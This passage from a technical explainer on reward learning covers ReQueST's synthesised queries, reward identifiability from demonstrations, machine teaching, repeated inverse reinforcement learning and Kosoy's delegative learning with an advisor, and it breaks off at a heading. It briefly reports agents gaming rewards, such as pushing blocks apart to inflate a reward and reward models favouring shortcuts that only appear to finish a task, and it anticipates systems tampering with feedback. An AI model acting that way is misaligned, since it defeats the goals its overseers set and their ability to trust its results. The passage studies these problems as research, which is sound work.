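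Suppose two of four networks estimate a 90 per cent chance that a state is unsafe and the other two estimate 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, and the disagreement score is about 0.53 bits. If all four estimate 50 per cent, the average is the same but the score is zero. The score is also zero if all four confidently make the same wrong prediction, so the method also requests labels for the events with the highest predicted reward. In a navigation task, the early labels showed neutral states at the lower left of a map and good ones further up and to the right. From these, the networks wrongly predicted that states past the goal would be even better. The first high-reward queries were therefore about the far corner, and the simulated user corrected the mistake by labelling it neutral.

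An informative scene may be nonsense to look at, so the program also weighs realism. It searches for the course of events $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ is one of the four scores, $p(\tau)$ is how probable the model considers the events, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. A high $\lambda$ keeps the questions close to what the model has seen. At zero, the program can ask about things that could never happen.

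In the navigation task, the agent started at the lower left in training and at the upper right, near a trap, in the test. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods could get feedback only on events their agents had actually caused. They did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of motion for the navigation task by hand, and their questions could place the agent anywhere on the map in a single jump. In the second task, a classifier had to recognise the digits 0 to 4 in the test when its training environment contained only 5 to 9, but the model that generated the questions had been trained on all ten. The program learned how actions change the scene from its own driving only in the third task, a car-racing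 game, and there training and test began in the same kinds of state. So none of the three experiments shows that a learned model can generate good questions about states missing from its own data. The supervisors were also programs with access to the right answers. In the first two tasks, when training and test did not differ, the method did no better than its rivals and sometimes did worse.

### The first trial with real people

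*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The task was to eat three apples in a three-dimensional arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and a model learned from their exploration to generate video of what the agent would see. One contractor then spent about ten hours rating 700 generated clips by drawing a curve between −1 and 1 to show how good each moment was. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 showed sequences of events that the reward model rated very good or very bad.

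The resulting agent ate two apples on average. A standard agent that learned by trial and error from the true reward ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Training with Rahtz and colleagues' method involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them slips by the contractors during exploration.

Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new model and collected new ratings. The agent's safety did not change significantly. In this case, the learned model helped teach the agent to avoid something absent from the model's data. The agent didn't need to know what a fall looked like, because the edge was visible and the contractors had marked the area around it as bad. Some dangers have no such visible warning signs. For example, they describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where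 a very small change can turn a safe state into one with a broken cup.

A second version of the arena resembles the example of the robot in the shower. It contained two red blocks, and the distance between them determined the standard agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and barely performed the task. The ReQueST agent learned from curves that a contractor drew outside the arena, so moving the blocks could not change them. It was the only agent that could do the task, although it sometimes touched the blocks in the smaller arenas.

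The contractors were told to rate how close the agent was to an apple, so under their ratings alone the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever without eating it. Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which usually meant that the agent had eaten the apple.

### A good rating of the wrong picture

Suppose a model shows the owner of the salad bowl two pictures. The owner gives 10 to a smooth, freshly oiled bowl and −10 to a cracked one. The robot now knows what the owner wants, but it still has to predict which result its sander would produce. Washing is worth 3, so sanding is the better choice only if the chance of a smooth result is above 65 per cent. The threshold was the same before the owner had said anything about sanding, but it then applied to the robot's belief about the owner and now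 applies to its belief about the wood.

This is progress because the robot can test a belief about wood on an old board, whereas no amount of practice with the sander would have revealed the owner's taste. For the porcelain cup, Rahtz and colleagues similarly suggest letting the model learn from dropped plastic cups and hoping that it generalises.

Until someone runs such a test, what the supervisor sees depends on the model's assumptions. In the arena with the red blocks, the model generated blocks in arbitrary places if the first image did not show where they were, and Rahtz and colleagues restricted the agent's starting positions to prevent this. A contractor who marks a made-up block as dangerous has labelled the picture correctly, but the label gives no information about that spot in the real arena. In principle, one could also run the finished agent inside the model to check its safety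 before letting it act, but Rahtz and colleagues' models did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the arena closely enough.

Even with an accurate picture of a state, the supervisor may be unable to judge it. Reddy and colleagues mention running a public transport system and choosing a sequence of drug treatments, where a person may watch everything that happens and still not know whether it went well. Rahtz and colleagues expect the same difficulty with future systems that tamper with their feedback in ways people cannot recognise.

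### Asking about what the lesson missed

Even a capable supervisor can overlook something. A person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may steer it carefully around a laptop but pay no attention to how close it comes to people. If the learner treats these demonstrations as showing everything the person cares about, the reward it learns will give little weight to the distance from people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposed a way to find and fill such gaps.

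The robot starts with a list of features, such as the distance to the laptop and how upright the cup is, and must learn a weight for each. An earlier method sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero, and adopts a flat belief about the weights of poorly taught ones, so that the careless part of the demonstrations no longer counts as evidence. It then shows the person two paths and asks which is better, choosing the pair for which the answer should be most informative about the weights. The measure has the same form as ReQueST's disagreement score, with many sampled sets of weights in place of the four networks. The uncertainty is now mostly about the weight for distance to people, so the robot picks paths that differ in that distance.

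Over 20 simulated set-ups, this beat the standard method by 13.0 per cent after five questions and by 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in a single set-up. Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature to concentrate on. In a study with 12 participants, the corrected prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, and using both worked better than using either alone. However, the robot in that study was given the true classification of the features, and in simulation, mistakes in the classification weakened the results.

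The explanation can also hurt learning. When only one feature was poorly taught, simulated runs with explanations improved quickly and then got worse. A person who attends only to the distance from people reveals nothing about how much that distance matters compared with the laptop.

Participants saw the paths in simulation, because letting a real arm carry out arbitrary movements is unsafe and a safety filter would have left only acceptable paths to compare. A lack of bad examples can make a reward model less accurate. In *Position*, a paper that calls on robotics researchers to share their failures, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) examined three leading reward models for robots. All three gave too much reward to behaviour that human evaluators would penalise, including unsafe contact and shortcuts that only appeared to complete the task. Tian and colleagues blame training data that consist mostly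 of successes, and found that adding even a modest amount of real bad behaviour improved the models. They also call for systems that generate bad examples artificially. ReQueST had already done this on a small scale in 2019, with its questions about behaviour predicted to earn the lowest reward. In the car-racing game, leaving those questions out hurt performance more than leaving out any other kind.

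Targeted questions can fill only the gaps that the robot can represent. Merker and colleagues assume that the list of features already contains everything relevant to the task. If the list has no entry for noise, the robot will never ask whether the person minds it.

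## Demonstrations from someone with fewer actions

A robot that learns from demonstrations can often do things that the person it watches cannot. Suppose a person leaves a hall every morning through door L or door R. A third door, T, has a bolt that is too high for the person but not for the robot. The person is noisily rational, with β equal to 1, and takes L on 73.1 per cent of mornings. According to the formula for noisy choice, L is therefore worth 1 more than R. As with sanding the salad bowl, no number of mornings would show what T is worth:

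| Value of L | Value of R | Value of T | How often the person takes L | Best door for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 | 73.1% | L |
| 1 | 0 | +100 | 73.1% | T |

The robot's regret is 101 if it opens T in the first case and 99 if it opens L in the second. Which door it opens depends on its prior.

### When features settle the third door

Designers rarely let a robot learn a separate number for every door. They usually assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, as with the robot arm that carried coffee. Write φ(L) for the list of L's features and *w* for the list of weights, so that the reward of L is *w* · φ(L). The person's choices then reveal the value of

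$$w \cdot (\varphi(L) - \varphi(R))$$

and the robot needs to know

$$w \cdot (\varphi(T) - \varphi(L)).$$

The first value determines the second, whatever the weights are, only if φ(T) − φ(L) is a multiple of φ(L) − φ(R).

Suppose the features are the minutes of walking and the number of sleeping babies the door wakes. L takes two minutes, R takes four, and neither wakes anyone. Since saving two minutes is worth 1, each minute of walking lowers the reward by 0.5. If T takes one minute and is silent, it differs from L only in walking time, by half as much as L differs from R, so it is worth 0.5 more than L. If T also squeaks and wakes a baby, its advantage over L is 0.5 plus the weight on waking babies. That weight could be −100 or +100 without changing how often the person takes L.

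The person doesn't have to open T to settle this. If they also had a squeaky door of their own, their choices would reveal the weight on babies. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for two environments with the same features and the same true weights. The result depends on the differences in features between possible courses of events in each environment. If the second environment contains a difference that can't be made by scaling and adding differences from the first, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

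As with the reward formula in the paperclip game, these extrapolations are only as good as the assumption of a weighted sum.

### Rewards that can change without changing the data

A reward function that does not use features can assign a separate number to every *transition*, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. Skalse and colleagues use *masks* to describe which of these numbers the data do not determine. A mask of a set of transitions lets the rewards for those transitions take any values while all other rewards stay the same.

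A transition is *impossible* if it has zero probability. Door T stays shut when the person pushes it, so the transition from the hall to the room behind T is impossible for them. A transition is *unreachable* if no possible sequence of events from a starting state includes it. Walking across the room behind T would be possible for someone already inside, but the person never gets in, so it is unreachable for them. Impossible transitions are also unreachable, so masking all unreachable transitions leaves the reward undetermined on more transitions than masking only the impossible ones.

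Which mask applies depends on the kind of feedback, even with unlimited data:

| Feedback | Rewards it leaves completely open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two possible stretches of events | Impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events from a starting state | Unreachable transitions |
| Demonstrations by a noisily rational person | Unreachable transitions |
| Demonstrations by someone who never errs | Unreachable transitions and, in effect, states that the best behaviour never visits |

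The first row allows the most feedback because the stretches can begin anywhere. A person could watch two clips filmed behind T and say which is better, even if they could never enter the room. Their answer would still not reveal the reward of the step through the door, for instance how much they mind damage to the bolt.

Flawless demonstrators reveal the least about the reward because they never take a worse option. Skalse and colleagues find that, for states these demonstrators avoid, the inferred reward only has to make going there no better than what the demonstrators did.

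### The same action with different odds

In the earlier tray example, the robot had the same actions as the owner but spilled more often, so the owner's average of 8 did not tell it what carrying a tray was worth. If a safe arrival is worth *x* and a spill *y*, any pair with 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 8 fits. The average for a robot that spills every other tray could be almost anything:

| Safe arrival | Spill | Owner's average | Robot's average |
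|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | −235 | 8 | −100 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| −15 | 215 | 8 | 100 |

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. It moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Their Theorem 4.2 concerns a learner that knows the reward only up to such changes and then faces new transition probabilities. They prove that, whatever numbers are assigned to the state-action pairs whose probabilities have changed, some reward function fits everything the learner knows and gives those numbers as the average rewards in the new environment. If the probabilities have changed for every action in every state, any policy could be the best one.

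Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three standard models of a demonstrator: one who acts optimally, one who is noisily rational, and one who maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. For all three, they conclude that demonstrations under one set of transition probabilities cannot guarantee that the learner will identify the optimal policies under another. Even a small change in the discount factor has the same effect in all but trivial environments.

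As with the dust behind the wardrobe, a robot that wrongly believes the person could have opened T will conclude that T is terrible because the person never used it. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models, a learner that is wrong about the demonstrator's transition probabilities has no guarantee of finding the right policy, even in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

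Theorem 4.2 relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the designer lets reward depend only on the present state and the action, no reward can be redistributed, although the masks remain. The theorem also allows rewards of any size. For a robot that spills 11 trays in 100, the average reward for carrying a tray could be 100, but only if a safe arrival were worth −912 and a spill 8,288. If the designer knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, this robot's average must be between 7.8 and about 8.02. For the robot that spills half its trays, the average could still be anywhere from 0 to about 8.9. So a designer who can put sensible limits on the rewards and accept a small loss may be able to tolerate a small change in the odds.

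### Two demonstrators with the same taste

A taller person who could unbolt T would supply the missing comparison directly. Two people with the same actions but different success rates can also reveal more together than either does alone. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) analyses this case for rewards that depend on the state and the action.

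Under their assumptions, exact knowledge of one person's behaviour determines the reward except for *potential shaping*. To shape a reward, give each state *s* an arbitrary number *v*(*s*) and add

$$v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

to the reward of action *a* in *s*, where γ is the discount factor and *P* gives the transition probabilities. The robot receives *v* of the state it is in and pays, on average, the discounted *v* of the state it moves to. It gets that payment back on the next step, so everything cancels except the first amount, which depends only on where it started.

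These payments cancel only for the right *P*. If a second person has the same reward but different transition probabilities, most changes that were invisible in the first person's behaviour show up in the second's. Adding the same constant everywhere always remains invisible. Nothing else does if

$$\operatorname{rank}\left[\,E - \gamma P^0,\; E - \gamma P^1\,\right] = 2|S| - 1,$$

where $P^0$ and $P^1$ hold the two people's transition probabilities, |*S*| is the number of states, and *E* copies each state's number to every action available there. Each block contributes |*S*| independent ways to shape the reward. The rank falls short of 2|*S*| by one because the two blocks share the constant, and any further overlap would lower it more. When the condition holds, the learner knows the reward well enough to use it under any transition probabilities.

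This does not help with a room that neither person can enter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that every state has some minimum chance of being visited under any policy, for example because people sometimes start there. Their result therefore covers differences in how well actions work, but not masks of unreachable transitions.

The result also assumes exact knowledge of what both people do. Example 3.3 in the same paper has two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1. State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and state 0 gives none. For the first demonstrator, the next state is 0 with probability 3/4, whatever they do. For the second, it is 0 with probability 1/4, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises that probability by a small amount δ.

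Suppose the learner gets the reward backwards and thinks that state 1 is worth −1. The first demonstrator can't influence anything and chooses at random, so the backwards reward fits its behavior perfectly. The second has almost no influence, so the backwards reward nearly fits its behavior too, with an error that shrinks with δ. The rank condition still holds for every δ above zero.

The mistake shows up in a third environment. In state 0, action 0 keeps the agent there and action 1 takes it to state 1, which it never leaves. (The paper's formula has the states the other way round, but the paper's numerical results match this version.) An agent of the kind in the paper leaves state 0 on about 79 per cent of its turns there when it has the true reward, but with the backwards reward it stays in state 0 about 96 per cent of the time. The average loss is about 4.81. For comparison, staying in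 state 1 forever would bring a discounted reward of 10.

In principle, more data would correct the learner. If δ is 0.01, the second demonstrator takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8 per cent of the time under the true reward and 50.2 per cent under the backwards one. A learner that starts with even odds between the two rewards would need roughly 113,000 observed choices in that state to reach odds of 100 to 1 for the true one. So although the reward is identified, a few thousand demonstrations would hardly help the learner tell the two apart.

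Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how far apart the two environments are. They treat the rewards that are invisible in each environment as a plane and take the angle between the planes. (In more than three dimensions there are several such angles, and the second smallest is the one that counts, since the shared constant makes the smallest zero.) The guaranteed error in a new environment is proportional to

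$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ measures how badly the learned reward explains the demonstrators and θ is the angle. When the angle is small, halving it makes the guarantee about four times worse. They also show that a reward learned from a single person transfers, with limited error, to environments that are similar enough to that person's. This agrees with the tray arithmetic, and it too needs a limit on how large the rewards can be.

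They concede that the constants in these guarantees tend to be large. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and the usual model of noisy choice, just two of the factors multiply to about two trillion. They also tested the idea in a grid world where wind sometimes pushed the agent one square too far. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. As the wind grew stronger, the angle between the two environments grew, and the learned reward worked better in two new environments. One had a south wind, and the other had no wind but rearranged actions.

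### Choosing environments to teach in

If some environments reveal more than others, a teacher can choose the more informative ones. Larian and colleagues developed a program for this called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT). It lists every constraint on the feature weights that any feedback in the training environments could provide. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most uncovered constraints, until the chosen environments cover them all. It selects individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

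The study, published in July 2026, used four kinds of feedback. Besides giving demonstrations and comparisons, the teacher could correct a run by showing a better one from the same start, or press an emergency stop to show that standing still was better than carrying on. The simulated environments came in two sets of 50, one of six-by-six grids and one of rooms with lava. The layouts in each set shared a single true reward. In the lava rooms, touching lava had a weight of −8, being next to it −2, distance from the goal −1 and each step −0.05. The researchers held out ten of the 50 layouts for testing and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They compared HSCOT with a teacher that had the same budget but chose its feedback at random.

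In the grids, HSCOT's learned rewards led to zero regret on the held-out layouts with every kind of feedback. In the lava rooms regret was close to zero, while random teaching left more in both sets. Emergency stops did worst. In the paper's maps of all 50 lava rooms, they left an average regret of 0.188, whereas each of the other three kinds of feedback left none. HSCOT also needed feedback from fewer environments on average, though sometimes only slightly fewer:

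| Feedback | Grids: HSCOT | Grids: random | Lava rooms: HSCOT | Lava rooms: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

An emergency stop compares a run only with a shortened version of itself, so it gives little information, and none about features the run never meets. A single demonstration rules out many alternatives, as in the rug example. With unlimited feedback, however, comparisons constrain the weights more, because they can also rank two bad options against each other. In one small grid, demonstrations left the narrowest range of possible weights at every budget tested, and comparisons came close only after 15 to 20 questions.

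The teacher in these experiments is a program that has the true reward and makes no mistakes, and the held-out layouts come from the same source as the training ones. Full coverage also includes only the constraints that the training environments can supply. If none of them contains a squeaky door, HSCOT can reach full coverage without determining the weight on waking babies.

### Correcting the robot after a surprise

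A designer who can't foresee which environments will matter can let the robot work and correct it when it goes wrong. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proposes a version of this. A person and a robot face a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking a car. The person also has a reward the robot doesn't know, which stays the same across tasks, such as a dislike of boxing in the neighbours' cars. The robot proposes a policy for each task. A policy that falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε counts as a surprise, and the person then demonstrates what they would have done.

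The robot keeps track of the unknown rewards that remain possible and acts as if the one in the middle were true. Each surprise rules out about half of the region, and the robot fits a new ellipsoid (a stretched ball) around the rest. However many tasks there are, the number of surprises is at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

where *d* is the number of unknown weights. For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also prove that an unlucky series of tasks can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d*.

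The robot may never learn the whole reward this way. If the tasks are all alike, it copies the first correction and causes no further surprises. What it hasn't learned does no harm until it gets a different task.

Corrections can provide information that the person's own behaviour could not. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that T is a good door and opens it. The person objects and walks through L. The robot learns that L is better than T because it opened T and gave the person a chance to object. It could not have learned this by watching the person choose between two doors, no matter how many mornings it watched.

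The opposite mistake is harder to correct. If T is worth +100 and the robot takes L, the person has to realise that T would have been better and then demonstrate going through a door they cannot open. Amin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the person can demonstrate the best policy in every task. In the version of their method that uses single demonstrations, the person takes over from the state where the robot went wrong, because they might never reach that state if they restarted the task.

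The method accepts that the robot will make mistakes, and the bound limits their number regardless of how harmful each one is. Amin and colleagues assume that the person's reward for any state lies between −1 and 1, which limits the damage, and that each task starts afresh, so a mistake in one cannot trap the robot in the next. Neither assumption would be very reassuring if opening T once released a flood.

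Learning is much faster if the robot can choose the tasks. In one design, the person starts in a randomly chosen state and can either stay there or move to a reference state worth zero. The robot attaches a known bonus or penalty to staying. If the person stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the state must be worth at least 0.5. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so if values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate each one to within 0.01. But the robot must be able to start the person in any state, including behind door T.

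### Acting while several rewards still fit

When no further feedback is available, the robot has to act on incomplete information. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their rule of minimising the worst-case loss with a simulated person called Alice. On a three-lane road, she assigns a value of 0.7 to passing a ball, 0.1 to passing a square and 0.2 to passing a triangle. The learner doesn't know these values and has to estimate how much more she would like a car that always steers right than one that always steers left. The true difference is 0.39.

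After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fit give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner cannot yet tell which car Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, finds the two extremes and returns the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward from the set could be off by up to 1.64. Rob-ReL only estimates how much better one policy is than another. Their general rule also covers planning under new transition probabilities, where the loss is the regret in the new environment, but they give no algorithm that works for every such problem.

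For the robot in the hall, L is worth 1 and T is worth between −100 and +100. Suppose the robot opens T with probability *q* and otherwise takes L. Its expected regret is 101*q* if T is worth −100 and 99(1 − *q*) if T is worth +100. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *q* = 0.495. Under the rule, the robot therefore opens T with a probability of almost one half, even though T may be a disaster, and its worst-case expected regret is about 50.

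A pessimistic robot would instead treat T as worth −100 and always take L, with a regret of 99 if T turns out to be worth +100. The two rules differ even more if T could be worth anything from −10 to +100. The pessimistic robot still never opens it, while a robot following Lazzati and Metelli's rule opens it nine times in ten, because that rule counts a missed gain as much as a loss of the same size. The person's choices between L and R don't help the designer decide which rule to use, and neither rule works until someone has set limits on what T could be worth.

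## An agent that can hand a decision to an advisor

The robot in the hall had to decide about door T by itself, but an agent might be able to hand a decision to someone else. In the home and away example, suppose the agent makes a single permanent choice and can hand it to a supervisor who knows what being away is worth and picks the better state. An agent with a prior of 0.92 can then expect 0.92 per step if it asks, 0.12 if it goes away without asking, and 0 if it stays home. An agent with a prior of 0.90 can expect 0.90 if it asks. Both agents ask, so the small difference between their priors no longer leads them to opposite choices.

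Delegation works only if the supervisor can act with the agent's means. Vanessa Kosoy, who has developed the idea since 2017, assumes the supervisor can. The supervisor, whom she calls an advisor, chooses from the agent's own list of actions, and the choice has the same effect as if the agent had made it. A person too short to reach the bolt on door T could open it with the robot's arm. Delegation therefore lets supervisors do things they physically couldn't do alone, but they still have to know whether T is worth opening.

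### When only the advisor knows the reward

In Kosoy's first version, delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), the agent knows neither how its environment works nor what the reward is, and the advisor knows both. On each turn, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor. If it delegates, it sees what the advisor does and what happens next, but not the reward. A reward *n* turns ahead has weight $e^{-n/t}$, so *t* sets how far ahead the agent plans.

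All the agent's evidence about the reward comes from the advisor's choices, so Kosoy needs a strong assumption about them. Write *V* for the best long-run value still achievable and *Q*(*a*) for the best still achievable after action *a*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The advisor is *strictly β-rational* if, in every situation,

$$P(a) \le e^{-\beta\,(V - Q(a))}\, \max_{b} P(b).$$

The advisor's most likely action must then be an optimal one, and the more long-run value an action loses, the less likely the advisor must be to take it. A noisily rational person meets this condition if they choose according to long-run value. Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss shrinks to zero as *t* grows if β grows faster than $t^{2/3}$ and the agent's prior gives the truth some probability.

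Kosoy's toy environment has three actions. One springs a trap, after which the reward is 0 forever. Another wastes the turn, and the third gives a reward of 1. The agent does not know which is which. *V* − *Q* is about 1 for the trap, because the agent loses all future reward, and about 1/*t* for a wasted turn.

If *t* is 1,000 and β is 200, the advisor may spring the trap with a probability of at most about 1 in 10⁸⁶, but need only prefer the good action to the useless one by 55 to 45. An agent that has seen the advisor take both actions, and starts with even odds about which is the good one, needs about 230 delegations on average to reach odds of 100 to 1, or 23 per cent of the horizon. If *t* is a million and β is 20,000, the preference can be as weak as 50.5 to 49.5, and the agent needs about 23,000 delegations, or 2.3 per cent of the horizon. Once the agent reaches those odds, it earns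 1 per turn, whereas the advisor would have continued to earn about half that.

No real advisor knows the environment completely. Kosoy also covers an advisor who acts on beliefs about the environment, provided the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated. The agent then does as well as possible, judged by the advisor's beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

The theorem allows for states in which the advisor becomes unreliable, for instance after being manipulated. But it requires the advisor to avoid such states as if the worst possible policy would take over afterwards. Kosoy thought this requirement much too strong, and *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* replaced it with a more general definition.

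### A merely sane advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) weakened the main assumption by letting the agent see the reward. In delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), the agent knows what each state is worth but not where its actions lead, so it needs the advisor mainly to keep it out of traps.

An agent cannot reliably avoid irreversible mistakes without help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an environment in which action *a* earns 1 per turn for as long as the agent keeps taking it, while *b* leads to a state worth 0 that the agent can never leave. A second environment is the same with *a* and *b* exchanged. Before its first move, the agent cannot tell which environment it is in, and each action leads to the permanent state in one of them. Over 1,000 turns, an agent that chooses its first action by coin toss earns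 on average about 500 less than one that knows the right action.

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning exclude this case. Some assume there are no traps, as the theorems on decoupled feedback did. Others let the agent start afresh after each task, as Amin and colleagues did. With an advisor who avoids traps, the agent needs to delegate only once, because the advisor takes *a* in the first environment and *b* in the second.

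Kosoy calls an advisor *ε-sane* if two conditions hold in every state:

1. Every action the advisor might take preserves the best achievable long-run value, in the limit of an ever longer horizon.
2. With probability greater than ε, the advisor takes an action that is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon.

The second condition is slightly weaker in the 2017 version. It allows an action if, as the horizon grows, the value lost by taking that action shrinks faster than the value lost by losing one turn.

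In the toy environment, wasting a turn counts as safe because missing one reward makes a negligible difference over a long future. An advisor who wastes nine turns in ten and earns a reward on the tenth is therefore sane for any ε below 0.1. This advisor would not meet DIRL's requirement that the advisor's most likely action be the best one.

Kosoy also defines a *locally* sane advisor for environments with corrupt states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable. This advisor has to be sane only in uncorrupted states, where it must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state. Some nearly optimal action must also be certain to avoid corrupt states. In the agent's hypotheses, corruption is then a trap with value 0.

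### How the agent decides when to ask

The DRL agent starts with *N* equally likely hypotheses. Each combines a set of transition probabilities with a rule for how the advisor behaves. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each stretch of *T* turns, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and plans to follow that hypothesis's best policy.
2. Before each action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor might take this action in this state under every one of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
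3. It updates the probabilities on the new state and on the advisor's action, if there was one.
4. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the check until the stretch ends, and delegates when no action passes.

In the toy environment, the three actions A, B and C can fill the three roles in six ways, so there are six hypotheses. Suppose that under each of them the advisor takes the good action one time in ten and the useless action otherwise. At first every action is the trap under two of the six hypotheses, so the agent delegates. Say the advisor takes B and the reward is 0. Then B is the useless action, and either A or C is the trap. The agent could safely take B, but the best action is A under one of the two remaining hypotheses and C under the other, and neither passes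 the check. The agent keeps delegating until the advisor takes C and earns 1. After that the agent takes C every time.

This takes ten delegations on average, nine of which are wasted. Over 1,000 turns the agent collects a reward of about 991, whereas the advisor alone would have collected about 100. The agent does better because it repeats the advisor's rare good choice instead of the common bad one. Always delegating would also be safe, but Kosoy points out that it may bring very little reward. If there are no traps, even an advisor who acts at random is sane.

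It is enough for the agent to have dropped every hypothesis under which the advisor would avoid the action in the current state, even if it has never watched the advisor there.

### Why asking becomes rare

Kosoy limits the number of delegations by counting information. Suppose the agent has drawn a hypothesis but delegates because its recommended action fails the check. The drawn hypothesis has a probability of at least η, and under it the advisor takes the action with a probability above ε. Some other hypothesis, also with a probability of at least η, rules the action out. Watching the advisor helps to tell these apart and brings an amount of information of at least the order of ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln *N*, so the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of

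$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

however long the agent runs.

Without the threshold η, one far-fetched hypothesis could keep the agent delegating indefinitely. But the threshold can make the agent drop the true hypothesis, with a probability of up to η(*N* − 1), and then nothing reliably keeps it out of traps. With 100 hypotheses and an η of 0.001, that probability can be nearly 10 per cent. A trap does more harm over a longer horizon, so η has to fall as the horizon grows. The designer must therefore choose the horizon in advance.

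Let *H* be the horizon, defined as 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With η shrinking as $H^{-1/4}$ and *T* growing as $H^{1/4}$, the regret per turn is at most

$$C\left(N^6 \ln N \left(\frac{1}{\epsilon} + |A|\right)(\bar{t} + 1)\right)^{1/4} H^{-1/4}$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions, $\bar{t}$ measures the cost of a mistake that the agent can recover from, and *C* is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Total regret grows as $H^{3/4}$ and delegations as $H^{1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the agent asks about ten times as often in all, and its regret per turn falls to a tenth.

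These results describe growth rates, and the constants are large. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions, an ε of 0.01, and both $\bar{t}$ and *C* equal to 1, the bound on regret per turn drops below 1 only when the horizon exceeds about 10¹⁵ turns. Regret per turn cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing for shorter horizons. An agent may still do well long before that, as in the toy environment.

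### What the advisor never does

Suppose there is a fourth action, D, which the advisor never takes. Under the true hypothesis, the advisor's probability of taking D is zero, so D fails the check as long as that hypothesis remains among the candidates, however many times the agent delegates. The agent is right to avoid D if it is a trap, but if D would earn 1 per turn and the advisor's best action earns 0.5, the agent gives up 0.5 per turn indefinitely.

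The regret bound does not cover this loss. The second condition requires the advisor to sometimes take an optimal action, so the theorem does not apply to an environment in which only D is optimal. One can relax the condition by requiring only that the advisor sometimes takes a "good enough" action, and then measure regret against the best policy built from such actions. The agent's regret on that measure can approach zero even though it still earns half a point less per turn than it could.

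Kosoy's agent therefore treats door T much as a pessimistic robot would, but a person who knows T is good can convince Kosoy's agent of this by choosing T once through the robot. The restriction on the agent is also looser than the one the commenter on Everitt's forum post had in mind, because the agent keeps its full list of actions and learns which of them the advisor might take.

The check applies to single actions, so the agent can combine them into a sequence that no advisor would produce. This is safe under the first condition, because each action preserves the best value achievable from the agent's current state. But the condition has to hold in every state the agent might reach, including those the advisor would never have reached alone.

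### Could anyone be that sane?

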